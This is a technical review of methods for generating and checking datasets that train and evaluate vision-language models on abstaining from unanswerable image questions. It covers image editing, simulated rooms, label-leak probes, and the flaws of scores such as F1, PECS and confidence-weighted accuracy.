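Chandu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V often fails to decline the unanswerable questions that it or GPT-4 wrote. They connect this to the "generative AI paradox", the hypothesis that models may not understand what they can create. A simpler explanation is that the model has more information when it writes a question, because it is told that the question must be unanswerable or it can compare two photographs and see what is missing. When it answers, it has only one photograph and no such hint. Under either explanation, a model that rarely abstains can still write useful training data for abstention.

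The finished dataset has 178,100 questions on 95,800 images. The extraneous class has 81,300 questions, and the four caption-based classes have 24,200 each, or 96,800 together. In the text of the paper, Chandu and colleagues give the number of caption-based questions as around 110,000, and they kept that figure in the version published in 2025, but only 96,800 is consistent with the stated total.

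### Damaging the evidence in existing test questions

Another way is to take benchmark questions with verified answers and destroy what each answer depends on. Madhusudhan and colleagues used this method to build MM-AQA, the benchmark on which they tested prompts and confidence thresholds. It has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable and 1,137 are answerable. Some come from ten science, engineering and medical subjects in MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with figures. The rest come from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

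The pipeline first identifies what a question depends on. For exam questions, a language model classifies the image as decorative, helpful, essential or the only source of information. The pipeline then damages essential images and rewrites the text of questions that don't need their image. Masking a drawing of a ladder, for instance, doesn't make a question unanswerable if the text already gives the ladder's length.

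Keyword rules sort document questions by type, so "how many" marks a counting question and "highest" marks a comparison. Counting questions go mainly to transformations that corrupt numbers, comparisons go to those that remove evidence, and questions about a particular year go to one that moves the question outside the period the document covers. Each transformation gets a score for how well it suits the question, and a balancing step favours the categories used least so far.

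The 22 transformations fall into eight families, with 13 transformations for exam questions and nine for documents. The table's last column shows the share of unanswerable questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined when it was sternly instructed to avoid mistakes and reasoned step by step.

| Family | Typical change | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Exams: missing visual information | Crop away half the image, or cover at least 70% of it with black rectangles | 26.2% |
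| Exams: occlusion ambiguity | Blur the image, darken it or lay bars across it | 43.3% |
| Exams: semantic unanswerability | Rewrite the question to ask for something the image cannot show | 78.5% |
| Exams: adversarial ambiguity | Rewrite the question so that several answers are defensible | 45.8% |
| Documents: evidence removal | Hide pages, or mask or blur figures | 86.4% |
| Documents: evidence corruption | Erase or change numbers, or merge table columns | 71.4% |
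| Documents: semantic contradiction | Add a note that conflicts with the document | 37.6% |
| Documents: inferential impossibility | Move the question to a year the document does not cover | 64.8% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is obviously missing, as with a hidden page, and try to recover an answer when the evidence is present but damaged. If so, training examples with partly masked figures are more useful than examples with missing pages, which strong models already handle fairly well. Some families have only about 50 to 80 questions, so small differences between families mean little.

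The low figure for contradictory notes may be due more to the labels than to the model. Those examples leave the original evidence intact and correct, and only add a note that disagrees with it. A reader could reasonably trust the document, answer from it and mention the conflict, but that counts as a failure on the benchmark.

Changing numbers raises a similar problem. If a table shows 45.2 where the original showed 47.1, and nothing else in the document conflicts with it, the question still has an answer, 45.2. Erasing a number is therefore safer for training than changing it. The pipeline also erases random words from the page, which is probably what makes many of these questions unanswerable.

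Rewritten questions can go wrong in other ways. One original question is how fast the bottom of a 25-foot ladder slides along the ground when it is 7 feet from the wall and the top is slipping down at 1 foot per second. The answer is 24/7, or about 3.4 feet per second. In the rewritten question, the ladder extends from 22 to 25 feet between the second and fifth seconds, the top slides at 1 foot per second "throughout this period", and the question is about the moment at zero seconds. It counts as unanswerable because it doesn't give the top's speed at that moment. A student who assumed the speed was the same all along would get about 3.0 feet per second. The rewritten question is also more than twice as long as the original, although the pipeline is supposed to reject anything over 120% of the input's length.

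The routing matches the type of damage to the question, but often doesn't put the damage in the right place. On exam figures, the black rectangles are placed at random, and the crop removes half of the image from a random side. Covering at least 70% of the figure compensates for the random placement, but the result doesn't look like a photo a person would take. A dataset builder who knows where the evidence is can make the question unanswerable by removing much less of the image.

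The starting questions and answers are free, but each altered question needs several model calls for sorting, rewriting and repeated checking. Madhusudhan and colleagues used the altered questions only for testing. Anyone who uses the method for training should avoid questions from the benchmarks they plan to report results on.

### Rendering a room in which the answer is known

The builder of a simulated scene knows each object's position and size, and what is behind a cabinet. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to build SpatialUncertain, which has 240 indoor scenes covering 43 room types. Holodeck, a layout program that uses GPT-4o to choose and place furniture, creates a room from a short description such as "a bedroom". AI2-THOR, a simulator, renders the room from any chosen camera position.

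To hide an object, the program picks a clearly visible target that is the only one of its kind in the room, such as a bookshelf. It then places another object, such as a storage cabinet, between the target and the camera. The visibility ratio measures how much of the target remains in view:

*r*<sub>vis</sub> = (target pixels visible with the occluder in place) / (target pixels visible with the occluder hidden)

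If the bookshelf covers 20,000 pixels without the cabinet and 600 with it, the ratio is 0.03. Zhang and colleagues call the occlusion partial if the ratio is at least 0.05 and full if it is lower, so an object classed as fully hidden may still be slightly visible. The ratio measures only the effect of the chosen occluder. If a sofa already hides half the bookshelf, it does so in both renderings and doesn't affect the ratio.

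The questions ask whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which of two objects is nearer and which is larger. Geometry determines the true answer to each, but not whether a viewer could work it out. When the target is fully occluded, the visibility question still has an answer, but the correct response to the other three is "Cannot determine". For partial occlusion, human reviewers kept only the questions they could answer reliably from what was visible. They also discarded about a third of the generated arrangements, mostly because the occluder didn't block enough or the change of viewpoint made too little difference. The labelling is therefore only partly automatic, and reviewing is a large part of the work. The occlusion part has 5,928 questions from 1,222 arrangements.

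The other part of SpatialUncertain deals with misleading evidence. The program takes two objects of the same kind, such as paintings, and renders them first from a point about equally far from both. It then moves the camera towards one of them. For two objects of different sizes, the measure of how misleading the view is compares their lengths in the image:

*r*<sub>proj</sub> = (length of the smaller object in the image) / (length of the larger object in the image)

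A ratio above 1 means the smaller object looks larger. Length in the image is roughly proportional to real length divided by distance, so a painting 60 cm wide seen from 1 metre looks 1.5 times as wide as one 80 cm wide seen from 2 metres.

Both paintings remain visible, and someone who allows for distance may still work out which is wider. Zhang and colleagues therefore count abstention on these views separately, as cautious rather than correct. An earlier version of the paper treated such views as unanswerable and abstention as correct.

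The failure seen in rendered rooms also occurs with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues collected 35 pairs of real indoor images, each showing the same two objects from two positions, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which object was larger. For 23 of the pairs, the model gave contradictory answers, choosing whichever object looked larger in each view.

The simulator can also produce a better view on request, so it can be used to test whether models ask for one when they need it. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time when told to choose, but only 22.6% of the time when it first had to detect that its current view was inadequate. A second view also helped more than depth information about the original one. A useful target reply for a misleading view would therefore be a request for a different view.

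### What training on simulated scenes achieved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on a mix of occlusion and perspective examples, then tested it on rooms it had not seen. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, answerable: correct | 53.1% | 74.6% |
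| Occlusion, unanswerable: abstained | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Misleading perspective: gave the true relation | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Misleading perspective: abstained | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| Misleading perspective: followed appearances | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The occlusion results are good because abstention recall rose without any loss of accuracy on answerable questions. On misleading views, the model stopped giving the wrong answers the views suggested, but mostly by abstaining. The percentages in the last three rows are all consistent with a test set of only 29 questions, which would mean the number of correct answers rose from one to four.

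The model's internal activity suggests why it didn't learn more. A simple classifier could easily tell from it which object looked larger in the image, but could barely tell which one really was larger. The LoRA training left the vision component unchanged, so the adapter probably had little information about real size to use, and abstaining was the best habit the model could easily learn.

The current version of the paper reports only this mixed training. The earlier version trained separate adapters on occlusion and on perspective to test whether practice on one kind of problem helps with the other. Its results are not directly comparable with the current ones because it counted abstention as the correct response to misleading views and reported different scores for the untrained model.

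| Training data | Occlusion, answerable | Occlusion, unanswerable | Misleading perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 41.0% | 42.9% |
| Occlusion only | 67.2% | 39.3% | 38.5% |
| Perspective only | 54.4% | 7.7% | 86.8% |
| Both | 70.3% | 62.8% | 76.9% |

Training on perspective questions alone taught the model to abstain when a view was misleading, but nearly stopped it from abstaining when objects were hidden. Training on occlusion questions alone didn't improve abstention even on occlusion questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention needs varied training data. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the occlusion adapter had one pass through its data, while the perspective adapter had two, at a learning rate more than three times as high. Also, only about 22% of the occlusion questions in the current benchmark are unanswerable. If the earlier training set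 was similar, most of its examples trained the model to answer rather than abstain, so that balance is worth checking before attributing the poor result to the kind of data.

### Matching the method to the kind of uncertainty

The best way to generate a pair depends mainly on what information would make the unanswerable question answerable. If another view of the same scene would provide it, the image has to change between the two examples. If the missing information is a clarification, an outside fact or something that only time will reveal, both examples can use the same photograph, but the question has to change.

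| Why the question can't be settled | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes an object that is absent | Remove the object by inpainting | Another copy or a reflection remains |
| The evidence is behind something or facing away | Render a scene, or take two real photographs | Rendered images look unlike real ones |
| The evidence is out of frame, too small or blurred | Crop, shrink or blur an answerable photograph | The damage misses the evidence |
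| A page or figure is missing from a document | Remove the evidence from an existing question | The answer appears elsewhere in the document |
| The viewpoint is misleading | Render a scene from two positions | The model abstains when it could reason or ask for another view |
| It needs outside facts or concerns the future | Write both questions from a caption | The photograph shows something the caption omits |
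| It has several readings | Write both questions from a caption | The target refuses when it should clarify |

Inpainting is the wrong choice for hidden evidence, as the medicine bottle example shows. If an editing program erases the printed dose, the label is blank, and the model should say that no dose is printed on it rather than ask the user to turn the bottle. A simulator can rotate the bottle and keep everything else the same. For a narrow application, though, it may be easier to photograph a few hundred bottles from the front and back, which gives realistic pairs with almost no doubt about which photo is answerable.

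Cropping is probably the most underused option for assistants that work with people's own photographs. If a dataset records where the relevant text or object is, a program can crop out just that part and leave a natural-looking picture. It can also crop out an equally large irrelevant area to make an answerable partner with the same kind of edit. Using a blank or swapped image takes even less work, but the mismatch is usually too obvious to give the model much practice with harder cases.

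The best way to improve questions written from captions is to show each finished pair and its photograph to a vision-language model and ask it to look for the answer. Chandu and colleagues used GPT-4V to write questions about edited images but worked from text descriptions for everything else. Vision-language models are now much better, so there is little reason to write questions about a photograph from text alone.

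## Removing invalid examples and giveaway cues

Some generated examples have the wrong label. For example, if an editing program deletes one red car but misses another behind it, the target reply "I don't see a car" is false. Others have the right label but contain a cue that reveals it. If every table with a blank cell comes with an unanswerable question, a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees a blank cell, regardless of the question. Someone who checks examples one at a time will catch the missed car but probably not the blank-cell pattern, which only shows across many examples.

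### How many labels are wrong

In Chandu and colleagues' work, one team member reviewed about 6,000 test examples made by inpainting and discarded about 1,200 (20%). The team reports no such check of the 24,000 training examples that the same pipeline produced from VQAv2. At the same error rate, about 4,800 of those would be invalid.

After review, the test set has about 2,300 unanswerable and 2,500 answerable questions. If the original 6,000 were split evenly, the reviewer rejected about 23% of the unanswerable questions and 17% of the answerable ones. At the same rates, the training set would contain roughly 2,800 examples that train the model to abstain when it could answer and 2,000 that train it to answer without a good basis.

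The main uncertainty in this estimate comes from the reviewer's judgement. With 6,000 examples, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. But a single person decided what counted as "reasonably answerable", and a stricter or more lenient reviewer might have arrived at a rate well above or below 20%. The rate is also weak evidence about the rest of the training set, because the 53,000 GQA examples come from a simpler pipeline that removes every recorded copy of an object, and the roughly 77,000 caption-based questions involve no editing. Chandu and colleagues call their synthetic data "rigorously quality-checked", but they describe checking only the inpainted test examples.

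Madhusudhan and colleagues automated most of the checking for MM-AQA. Two VLMs review each altered question without seeing the original. If both call it unanswerable, it goes into the benchmark. If both answer it and justify the answer, the pipeline tries a different alteration, up to five times. If they disagree, a person decides. After these steps, 12% of the exam questions and 17% of the document questions were still rejected. Rejections were most common for corrupted document evidence (22%), often because the answer could still be recovered from context after the numbers were changed. The 12% and 17% rates look better than 20%, but they count only the failures that remained after the retries, so the first attempts must have failed more often.

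The checkers came from the same model families that Madhusudhan and colleagues later tested, a limitation they acknowledge. A wrong label gets through if both checkers overlook the same small but legible number. The pipeline also discards a valid example if both confidently invent an answer, and this is exactly the kind of example that models tend to get wrong. An earlier step can discard more of these examples because it rejects altered questions that a VLM answers with medium or high confidence, whether or not the image supports the answer. The benchmark may therefore understate how often these models guess.

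Three human annotators also judged a sample of 200 examples from each part of the benchmark and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable labels, which suggests the checkers are reliable. But the annotators used the benchmark's own definition of "unanswerable", so their agreement doesn't show whether a question still has an answer when a contradictory note is added to a correct document.

### Models that write good questions can be bad checkers

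GPT-4V helped to write the questions in Chandu and colleagues' dataset, but it scored only 71.7% on a sample of 100 from each class, probably in part because it had extra information when writing them. It did better on the epistemic classes (78.6%) than on the aleatoric ones (61.3%).

Some of GPT-4V's apparent failures may also be labeling errors. GPT-4 wrote all the aleatoric questions from captions, so GPT-4V could be marked wrong for a correct answer based on something in the photograph that the caption left out. When a model answers a question labeled "unanswerable", either the model guessed or the label is wrong, and someone has to look at the picture to tell which. These cases are the best place to start a manual review.

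VLMs recognise far more unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether the image is sufficient, so a checking prompt should ask for that judgement. But He and Chen's results on the VAD-R test set show that some models achieve a high recognition rate by calling most questions unanswerable, which is a serious fault in a checker.

| Model, asked to judge | Unanswerable questions it recognised | Answerable questions it called unanswerable |
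|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.0% | 6.7% |

The right-hand column shows roughly how often each model would approve a wrong label. Suppose a builder has 1,000 supposedly unanswerable examples and 200 of them are really answerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 would approve about 913, of which 13.5% would be wrong. Qwen3.8-27B would approve about 701, of which 1.9% would be wrong. The lower error rate is worth losing another 200 examples, since generating more is cheap. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than ordinary answerable questions, so both error rates are likely too low. Qwen3.6-27B's result also looks better than it should, because He and Chen used that model to choose the unanswerable questions.

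### Testing whether the label leaks

To find giveaway cues, He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question (with any answer options) or the image, but not both, and recorded its internal activity just before it would have started to reply. They then trained a small two-layer neural network, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the question was answerable. The VLM itself stayed unchanged. They trained the probe on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until every question had been tested. They kept questions about the same image together, so the probe couldn't score well by remembering images.

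If answerability depends on whether the question and image fit together, neither one alone should be enough to predict it. The table shows the probe's accuracy on MM-UPD, UNK-VQA, VAD-R and TUBench, which covers computer code, geometry, tables and photographs.

| Questions | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD: correct option missing | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD: options do not fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% |
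| MM-UPD: image does not fit the question | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench: tables | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| TUBench: geometry | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench: photographs | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| TUBench: code | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The probe reached 90.2% over the whole of MM-UPD from the text alone. Some of this is harmless. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), which introduced MM-UPD, defines one problem type by answer options unrelated to the question, and recognizing these doesn't require the image. But detecting that the correct option is missing should require it, and the probe probably relied on there being one fewer option. *Dr. No* still uses MM-UPD, with a score that requires a model to solve the original question as well as reject the altered one. Solving the original does require the image, but a model could still reject the altered question by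 counting options.

In TUBench's table questions, the unanswerable versions have blanked-out cells, and the probe identified them almost perfectly without seeing the questions. According to *TUBench* (2024), people wrote the unanswerable questions by hand, so human authorship does not prevent such cues.

In most rows, one figure is close to 50% and the other is much higher, which is what contrastive pairs would produce. If the same question appears with both an intact and a blanked table, the question can't reveal the label, but the blank cell can. If the same diagram appears with two questions, any cue has to be in the wording. Pairing therefore removes cues from the part the two examples share, but not from the part that changes, unless the builder varies that part further. For the tables, the builder can fix this by adding answerable questions about tables in which some other cell is blank.

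Raw accuracy can be misleading when the labels are unbalanced. Within UNK-VQA, the text-only probe scored highest on questions about masked objects, at 61.5%. But 61.5% of those questions are unanswerable, so always guessing "unanswerable" does equally well. The 57.4% in the first row of the table has the same explanation.

### What a near-chance result means

A probe can also fail because it is weak or because the labels are noisy. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) tested whether several methods could separate answerable from unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, using an older VLM, InstructBLIP. The methods were the model's confidence, the match between image and question, and probes trained on the model's internal activity. None had an AUROC above 54.3%, even with both the image and the question. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random answerable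 question above a random unanswerable one, so 50% is guessing. If methods with the full input do no better than this, a near-chance result from the image or the question alone is weak evidence that UNK-VQA is free of giveaway cues.

The evidence for VAD-R is better because He and Chen could separate its two classes when the model had both inputs. A simple measure of internal activity reached an AUROC of 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and almost 95% for the 7B model. So the information that separates the classes is in the combination of inputs, and the probes found little of it in either input alone. But He and Chen trained the VAD-R probes on only 240 questions at a time, compared with about 12,000 for MM-UPD, and a probe trained on so little data could miss a weak cue. They could have used the 1,226 training questions as well.

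He and Chen did not include Chandu and colleagues' dataset in the comparison. Its inpainted pairs use the same question for both images, so any giveaway cue must be in the image, and the images with traces of editing are always the ones on which the model should abstain. As a control, Chandu and colleagues used answerable examples with random objects removed. They report that this hardly changed performance, but give no figures.

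That result suggests that a model can do equally well when traces of editing are a less reliable guide to the label. It doesn't show that the model trained on the released data ignores those traces, because two models can get the same score in different ways and the traces also predict the label in the test set. A more direct test would be to remove something irrelevant to the question from photographs that this model answers correctly, and count how often it then abstains.

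The control does not apply to the caption-based classes, where both questions are about the same photograph and the leak would be in the wording. Chandu and colleagues say their temporal questions are about the present when answerable and the future when unanswerable, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a question contains "will" or "going to". A question-only probe would take little compute and would show how much of each class this kind of rule can solve.

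MM-AQA may have a similar problem. The abstention rate is high on one family of rewritten exam questions, and Madhusudhan and colleagues say this is because the text alone reveals the fault.

### How VAD-R went from 30,386 questions to 1,852

He and Chen's own dataset shows what a serious attempt at both kinds of cleaning involves.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| A large VLM writes questions about DOCCI photographs, and a first quality filter removes the worst | 30,386 |
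| A question-only probe removes those whose wording gives away the label | 8,357 (4,066 unanswerable) |
| A second VLM checks the unanswerable questions against the photographs | 926 unanswerable |
| He and Chen add an equal number of answerable questions | 1,852 |

In the second stage, they ranked questions by the probe's loss, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. They set cutoffs to keep roughly the hardest third of each type, but only 28% remained, perhaps because the probe had trained on many of the questions it was scoring and had partly memorised their labels. Scoring each question with a probe not trained on it would avoid this.

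Filtering for questions that are hard to guess tends to raise the share of wrong labels, so the label check has to come afterwards. Suppose the generator labels "What colour is the bicycle?" as unanswerable when the bicycle is in plain view. The probe predicts "answerable" from the wording, so the loss is high and the filter keeps the question.

In a strict label check, Qwen3.6-27B saw the photograph, the question and the proposed explanation of why it was unanswerable, and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only the 23% of questions that scored at least 0.8 stayed in the dataset. Many of the other 77% were probably doubtful rather than wrong. Showing the model the explanation may have made it more likely to agree.

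The answerable questions didn't go through this check, although the probe would have raised the share of errors among them too. A person audited 100 test questions of both kinds and found 93 correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. With a sample of that size, the true share of correct annotations could be from about 86% to 97%. Even a perfect model would probably lose a few points on VAD-R to wrong labels, so small differences between high-scoring models mean little.

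### What heavy filtering costs

The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it leaves a smaller dataset. He and Chen needed about 33 candidates for each unanswerable question they kept. At that rate, matching the 76,600 unanswerable training questions in Chandu and colleagues' dataset would take about 2.5 million candidates. VAD-R has only 1,226 training questions, and He and Chen added 3,406 examples from other datasets to train their models.

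Filtering can also create new cues. The probe's hardest questions are largely those whose wording points to the wrong label, so a model trained on them could learn the original cue in reverse. He and Chen's final probes showed no sign of this, but they used very little data and could have missed it.

A third drawback is that filtering changes what the dataset covers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe this for VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. Its questions are all answerable, but many have predictable answers. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. Brown and colleagues used handwritten rules to remove 54% of the questions. The score of a model fine-tuned on similar questions then fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. But the rules removed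 86% of one type of question about directions and only 2% of an easier version of it, so Brown and colleagues released the result as a separate benchmark.

They also compared their filter with removing the same number of questions at random, which He and Chen did not do. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a filter has removed the cues or just made the dataset smaller. Random removal left the gap between the scores with and without video at 12.4 points, while the filter widened it to 16.7. On MMMU, where they found few patterns to learn, the filter did no better than random removal.

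Heavy filtering makes more sense for test data than for training data, because a test set can be small and a strong cue can make its results meaningless. For training, it is usually better to make a cue unreliable by adding examples that contradict it, such as an answerable question about a photograph from which an object irrelevant to the question has been removed. Weak cues in training data may not need fixing if they also hold in real use. For example, a photograph usually can't settle a question about what will happen next.

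### Checklist

1. Have two people independently check about 200 random examples from each generation method, including training data and answerable questions. If 10% are wrong, a sample of that size gives the error rate to within about four points.
2. Use a checking model from a different family than the generator and the models to be trained or tested. Measure how often it approves wrong labels on a hand-checked sample before relying on it.
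3. Show the checker the actual photograph and ask whether it is sufficient to answer the question. Don't show it the generator's explanation. Review disagreements by hand.
4. Train question-only and image-only probes on each class separately, keeping all questions about the same image together. Compare the results with always guessing the more common label.
5. Train a probe on the question and image together as well. If it also does no better than chance, the other two results mean little.
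6. Fix leaks by adding counterexamples or rewriting questions before deleting anything.
7. If deletion is necessary, compare it with random removal. Then train new probes on what is left and check the labels again.
8. Count the examples of each kind of uncertainty before and after filtering, and generate more of any kind that has nearly disappeared.

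## Choosing the scores before training

Anyone who picks a score after training a model can usually find one that improved. This is a particular danger with abstention, because training that reduces guessing often increases false abstention. A builder should therefore choose the scores, the prompt and the grader before the first training run, and record the untrained model's scores.

### Three models on the same test

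Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. One model never abstains and gets 70 of the answerable questions right. A second abstains on every question. A third, selective model answers 90 of the answerable questions, gets 60 of those right, and abstains on 80 of the unanswerable ones.

| Score | Never abstains | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 35% | 50% | 70% |
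| Accuracy on answerable questions | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| False abstention | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| F1 on the unanswerable class | 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| PECS | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Overall accuracy counts an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct, so the model that always abstains beats the one with 70 right answers. The model that always abstains ranks first on abstention recall, while the model that never abstains ranks first on both false abstention and accuracy on answerable questions.

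F1 combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that are correct. The selective model abstains 90 times, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 80/90 and its recall is 80/100. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.84. It ranks the three models sensibly, but it gives 0.67 to a model that refuses every question. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. If the selective model got all 90 of its answers wrong, its F1 would still be 0.84.

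Overall accuracy and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. If only 100 questions in 1,000 are unanswerable and the models behave as before, the never-abstaining model gets 63% overall and the selective one 62%, while the selective model's F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.59. In abstention benchmarks, often about half the questions are unanswerable, which is probably far more than in most applications, so these two scores are a poor guide to how a model will do in use.

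PECS, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, comes from Pramono and colleagues, who introduced it for their physics videos:

PECS = accuracy on answerable questions × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

The difference in the brackets is zero for any model that abstains equally often on both kinds of question, including models that never abstain, always abstain or abstain at random. The selective model scores 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.42. PECS uses only rates within each kind of question, so the proportion of each kind doesn't affect the score.

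PECS counts abstaining on an answerable question as an error, even if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. Suppose the selective model learns to abstain on the 30 answerable questions it was getting wrong. It still gives 60 right answers and now gives no wrong ones on answerable questions, but its false abstention rises from 10% to 40%, and its PECS falls to 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.24. PECS is suitable when the aim is to judge whether the image contains the evidence, but not when the model should also abstain because it is bad at a task, such as counting a crowd.

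A single product also doesn't show how much accuracy and abstention each contributed to the score. A model with 84% accuracy and a difference of 0.5 between its two abstention rates also scores 0.42. Publishing the five counts behind the scores is better because readers can then compute whichever score they prefer. The counts are right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions, and abstentions and answers on unanswerable ones. For the selective model, these are 60, 30, 10, 80 and 20.

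### How Chandu and colleagues grade replies

Free-text answers need a grader, because "red", "It's red" and "a red car" are all correct. Chandu and colleagues use LAVE, an existing method in which a language model compares a reply with a reference answer and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. They add a step for "I don't know":

1. The judge, a small model called Mistral-7B, decides whether the reply is a refusal. If so, the program replaces it with a standard "I don't know" label. It treats the reference answer in the same way, unless the benchmark already labels the question as unanswerable.
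2. If either the reply or the reference now carries that label, the score is 1 if both do and 0 otherwise.
3. If neither does, the judge compares them as usual.

The average of this score over all questions is overall accuracy with partial credit, so a model that always abstains gets about 50% on the balanced test set. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored lower, at 47.5%.

In the refusal step, the judge's instructions give "Nothing" as an example of a refusal, in reply to a question about what a person is holding. If the person's hands are empty and the reference answer is "nothing", a judge that follows the example changes the reference to "I don't know". A model that answers correctly and one that abstains then both get full marks. The paper also lists "offering a reasonable guess" as a way for a model to express a refusal, which contradicts the judge's instructions on hedged guesses.

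### An F1 with two possible meanings

Chandu and colleagues define their F1 in one line, as the F1 score "only on the unanswerable questions". This would usually mean the F1 in the table above, which treats "unanswerable" as the class to detect and penalizes false abstentions. But read literally, it means excluding the answerable questions. Every abstention would then be correct, so precision would always be 100%, and a model that abstained on every question would score 100.

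The published numbers are compatible with both readings. After fine-tuning on the paper's data, Qwen-VL-Chat has an F1 of 85.5 and an accuracy of 78.6%. Under the literal reading, its abstention recall is about 75%. Under the usual reading, its recall could range from 75% with no false abstention to 100% with false abstention of about 34%. Assistants at the two ends of that range would behave very differently, and readers can't determine from the two published scores which one the model resembles.

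The usual reading is more likely, since the literal one would make the score nearly pointless. Under it, a model that always abstains would get an F1 of about 66 on this test set, and the untrained Qwen-VL-Chat got 66.1. An improvement from 66 to 85 is therefore an improvement over always abstaining, and a builder needs the false abstention rate to know how much of it comes from better judgement.

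At least one of the published F1 scores is also wrong. For a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on the paper's data, the paper gives 84.4 on the epistemic classes, 42.1 on the aleatoric ones and 85.3 in total. The total is supposed to be an average over the classes, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The figures for Qwen-VL-Chat are consistent.

### Scores that use the model's confidence

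Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. An evaluator sorts the replies into bins by confidence and computes, for each bin *b*, the average confidence and the share of replies that are right. With *n*<sub>b</sub> replies in the bin and *N* in total,

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) · |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Suppose a model gives ten replies at 90% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 50%, of which five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. Lower is better, but a low ECE doesn't necessarily make a model useful. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which replies to trust.

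In selective prediction, a program withholds low-confidence answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. On all 200 questions of the example, the selective model gives 110 answers, so its coverage is 55%. It is wrong on 30 answerable questions and on the 20 unanswerable ones it answered, so its risk is 50/110, or 45%. On the answerable questions alone, its coverage is 90% and its risk is 33%. Reports of risk and coverage should therefore state which questions they include.

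Chandu and colleagues object that none of these scores combines correctness with confidence, and propose confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct reply adds the model's confidence *p* to the score, a half-correct one adds *p*/2, and a wrong one subtracts *p*. Unlike plain accuracy, this score penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

The trouble is that it also rewards exaggeration. If the model's true chance of being right is *c*, and partial credit is set aside, its expected score is

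*cp* − (1 − *c*)*p* = *p*(2*c* − 1)

The expected score rises with the reported confidence *p* when the chance of being right, *c*, is above one half, so the best confidence to report is 100%, or zero if *c* is below one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.12 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

The Brier score, a much older measure, doesn't have this flaw. It is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Its expected value is

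*c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*² = *c*(1 − *c*) + (*p* − *c*)²

The model controls only the last term, which is smallest when *p* equals *c*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while stating 100% confidence gives 0.40.

The published results show this effect. The fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat has a confidence-weighted accuracy of 49.4, but it would have scored at least 57 if it had given the same replies with 100% confidence in each. Chandu and colleagues support their metric by showing that, across variants of their models, it rises with accuracy and falls as ECE rises. But when models are overconfident, any gain in accuracy lowers ECE by itself, so this correlation doesn't show that the metric rewards honest confidence. They also suggest using the metric as a reward in training, which would be a mistake because it would train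 the model to report full confidence in any answer it thinks is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The source of *p* matters as well. Chandu and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probabilities of the next word being "yes" or "no":

*p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Computing *p* requires access to the model's probabilities, so they don't report it for GPT-4V. It comes from a separate question asked after the answer, so it isn't the confidence a user would see. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown will get a high *p* for everything. When they used *p* to decide when a model should abstain, they extended their search to cutoffs as high as 0.99 because the models were so often overconfident.

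Madhusudhan and colleagues tried using a similar self-check to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.5 should abstain. At the best cutoff, the model abstained on about 85% of the unanswerable questions in MM-AQA. But it correctly answered only 29% of the answerable exam questions and 35% of the answerable document questions, about half its normal rates. Self-checking may work better for other models, but a builder should test that before basing a main score on it.

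### Putting a price on mistakes

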